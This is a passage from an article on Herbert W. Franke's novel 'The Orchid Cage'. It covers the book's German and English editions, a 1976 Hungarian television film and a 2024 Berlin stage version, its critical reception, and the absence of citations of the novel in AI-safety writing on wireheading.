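In 1982 Goldmann issued a revised German text. Revised versions of *The Mind Net* and *Die Glasfalle* (The Glass Trap) appeared at about the same time, so Franke was apparently revising his early novels as a group. The SF Encyclopedia lists the text as revised but doesn't describe the changes. Franke may have altered the story or only updated the technical vocabulary. Priest and Bofill finished their translations before the revision, so García, who quotes from Bofill's, is quoting the older version.

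Goldmann reprinted the novel in 1986 in one volume with *The Mind Net* and *The Ivory Tower*. Suhrkamp first published it in 1989, in an edition by Franz Rottensteiner, who also ran its series of fantastic literature. Hans Esselborn, in his obituary of Franke in the yearbook edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz, calls the series a first high point in the recognition of science fiction in Germany. Interest fell in the 1990s, Suhrkamp closed the series, and Franke's novels went out of print. Esselborn got to know Franke because he wanted some of the novels for a university seminar and had to ask him for them. Since 2014 Esselborn and Ulrich Blode have edited a collected edition of Franke's work, planned to run to more than thirty volumes.

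In 2024 Springer, best known as a scientific publisher, released a new English translation in its "Science and Fiction" series. Author Wars lists the translator as unknown. The novelist Dietmar Dath wrote the foreword and Esselborn the afterword.

### A Hungarian film and a Berlin stage version

*The Orchid Cage* is the only one of Franke's novels to have become a film, according to Campoamor Stursberg, who dates it to 1976 and names András Rajnai as the director. The Hungarian-language entry for *Az orchideák bolygója* on the film database TheTVDB lists a release date of 17 March 1976, a length of 51 minutes and the state broadcaster Magyar Televízió as producer. The film has the same title as the 1970 translation, so Rajnai probably worked from that.

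The synopsis on TheTVDB differs from the novel in an important way. In the synopsis, the people on the planet had everything they needed, spent their time only on pleasure and gradually degenerated into motionless orchids, which machines feed and entertain. Humans who are also just amusing themselves then arrive and soon turn into orchids too.

Franke only implies that Earth is heading the same way. In the film, the visitors themselves apparently become plants, which makes the warning much harder to miss. But the novel's visitors act through duplicates, and someone who loses a duplicate could hardly become a plant through it. Rajnai may have left out the duplicates, or the synopsis may be compressing a prediction about humanity into a sentence. In the synopsis, more of the blame also falls on the inhabitants, who decayed because they did nothing but enjoy themselves, and there is little about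 what the machines did to them.

Rajnai's speciality was chroma keying, an electronic technique that replaces a plain coloured background behind the actors with another picture. Panka (2022) describes in *Lemon Juicers in Space* how he used it to make science fiction cheaply. *The Adventures of Pirx* (1972–1973), a television series based on stories by Stanisław Lem, was originally estimated at 96 million forints, and Rajnai offered to make it for 4 million. The crew built a space station out of a plastic breadbasket and a lemon juicer, both still easy to recognise. Most of the first reviews were unfavourable, and Rajnai later disowned the series. But he kept using the method, and in 1974 he founded an "Electronic Research Group" at the broadcaster.

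The Franke film came two years later. If Rajnai kept the novel's medieval town, which turns out to be a projection, chroma keying at least suited the story. The subject may also have suited Hungarian television. Panka writes that censors allowed science fiction to be spectacular but not subversive. A population ruined by having everything could pass as satire on the capitalist West, though Hungarian viewers could also apply it to socialism's own promises of plenty.

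The stage version is *Sandfiction 4K: The Orchid Cage*, by the artists' group Kaleidolux. Franke's foundation, Art Meets Science, announced it as the closing event of the Generative Art Summit in Berlin on 6 July 2024, with an introduction by Dath. According to the announcement, the performance builds up to the trial and the Machine's revelation about the planet's inhabitants. The announcement was advance publicity, so it shows what the group planned but not how the performance went.

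The play puts the trial at its climax, which makes the visitors' guilt the main question and gives the Machine, as judge, a much larger part. In the book, the trial comes after three long attempts to get into the city, and most of the story is exploration. The film, judging by its synopsis, is mostly about pleasure and decay. Neither adaptation seems to have much room for the novel's slow detective work.

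### Reviews and critical judgments

The American writer and editor Lester del Rey reviewed the DAW edition in the March–April 1974 issue of *Worlds of If*, according to Author Wars. His column, "Reading Room", ran on pages 34–42, according to FantLab's *Worlds of If, March-April 1974*. Neither listing gives his opinion of the book. A brief search found no German reviews from the 1960s, though some may well survive in newspapers and fan magazines. For now, the critical record consists almost entirely of later judgments by people who already knew about computer games and virtual reality.

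Critics most often complain about the writing. The SF Encyclopedia calls the novel complex but describes Franke's manner as "typically speculative and somewhat dry". The Bedlam Files is much more enthusiastic, calling the book "an amazing feat of imagination", but says the atmosphere and characters could be stronger, weaknesses it considers common in older science fiction.

Two academic critics treat the coldness as deliberate. García places the novel in "hard" science fiction, which uses scientific language and reasoning to make its inventions believable. García quotes a description of such writing as logical in method and "objective and cold" in effect, and thinks it fits Franke exactly. Campoamor Stursberg reads Franke's short, precise sentences, full of acronyms and technical terms, as depicting people who are losing the ability to talk to one another. This reading suits *The Orchid Cage*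 quite well, since its visitors can kill a companion and carry on with the game. It does not answer the criticism in The Bedlam Files, though, because a reader can see why the characters are flat and still find them dull.

The SF Encyclopedia's one-sentence summary is less reliable than its remark about style. The summary describes the subject as the planet's "profound transformative effects" on its explorers. The visitors become curious for a while, but nothing suggests that they go home changed. The description would fit Rajnai's film better.

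Critics agree most readily that Franke was early to write about virtual worlds. The Bedlam Files compares the novel to a Philip K. Dick thriller with added science, and calls it a forerunner of Daniel Galouye's *Simulacron-3* (1964) and Dick's *Ubik* (1969), two novels in which the characters' world is not what it seems. Esselborn writes in his obituary of Franke that the author discovered virtual worlds in 1961, long before William Gibson, the novelist who made "cyberspace" a familiar word in the 1980s. Campoamor Stursberg admires how precisely Franke anticipated virtual reality, and credits him with warning that its users will no longer be able to tell their real identity from an artificial one.

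The praise is deserved but needs qualifying, because Franke's planet is a real place. The duplicate bodies are closer to what engineers now call telepresence, the operation of a machine at a distance, than to a simulated world. The warning about identity fits *The Mind Net* better. In that book, a state examines people by feeding false realities into their brains, and they lose track of which life is theirs. The visitors in *The Orchid Cage* seem to know clearly which body is their own.

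García is more interested in Franke's pessimism than in his predictions, and compares the novel with Ernst Jünger's *The Glass Bees* (1957), in which the industrialist Zapparoni makes automata. Both writers worry that machines are displacing what is human. Jünger's narrator mourns an older, rural way of life, but the automata also enchant him, and he half believes that they have opened a new and more beautiful age of art. In Franke's novel only René feels anything like this, and García treats him as an exception to the book's outlook. García considers Franke's pessimism more authentic because Franke offers neither a lost past nor a redeeming beauty. The novel ends with a species that has everything and has stopped thinking, which undercuts García's emphasis on nuclear war but not this comparison, since such an ending leaves even less room for consolation.

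Rachel Cordasco, who runs a website on translated science fiction, writes that Franke asks what exploration really means, and what explorers owe to those they find "(or don't find)". She is discussing his work in general, in a joint review of one of his short stories listed on Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* page, but her point suits this novel especially well because the visitors assume they have found nobody and behave accordingly. Cordasco focuses on the humans' conduct, as does the Berlin stage version, whereas most other critics concentrate on the technology.

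The warmest praise comes from people with a stake in the book. Springer describes Franke as "widely held to be the most important German-language science-fiction writer" in a blurb that LibraryThing reprints. Christian Caron, an executive publisher at Springer, calls the novel one of the most impressive literary warnings about "technology-driven human evolution and immortality" in a statement on the foundation's page. In the foreword, Dath credits the novel with combining "the urgency of prophetic horror with the calm sobriety of true wisdom". Dath is a respected novelist and may mean it, but a foreword is meant to recommend the book. His praise is also slightly awkward, because Art Meets Science reports that Franke never saw himself as a prophet and wanted only to offer models of a future that was already emerging.

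Esselborn has probably done more than anyone to explain Franke's work, but he is also its co-editor and describes Franke as a friend. His detailed readings are valuable, though his claims about Franke's importance need support from more independent critics. The SF Encyclopedia provides some. It counts Franke among the first contemporary German science-fiction writers whose work ranked with that in English and other European languages, and records that the European SF Society named him a Grand Master in 2016. Both judgments concern his whole career rather than *The Orchid Cage* specifically.

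### The novel in writing about AI safety

A limited search found no AI-safety paper or forum post that cites *The Orchid Cage*. The closest match is The Conversation's history of wireheading, an article for general readers. It misdates the book to 1963, the year of the Goldmann paperback. Turchin and Denkenberger's paper on wireheading and the decline of civilisation opens with a survey of fiction on the subject that does not include Franke.

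Literary critics connect the novel with AI. Campoamor Stursberg lists the development and possible risks of artificial intelligence among Franke's subjects, and the foundation calls the Machine an AI. But both are writing about Franke, and evidence that he influenced AI safety would have to come from AI safety writing that mentions him.

The lack of citations is unsurprising, since DAW's edition was decades old by the time AI safety became a research field, and most of that field's early discussion took place in English. An English-speaking researcher looking for a story about overprotective machines could easily find Williamson's "With Folded Hands", but would probably have found Franke's novel only by luck or in a second-hand bookshop. Researchers could also reach the same idea by starting from Olds's rats or from a badly chosen reward. Someone in the field may have read the book without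 mentioning it, but there is no evidence that it influenced research on wireheading or alignment. Springer's edition has made the novel easier to find since 2024, and Caron says he hopes it will encourage readers, especially working scientists, to write fiction of their own.
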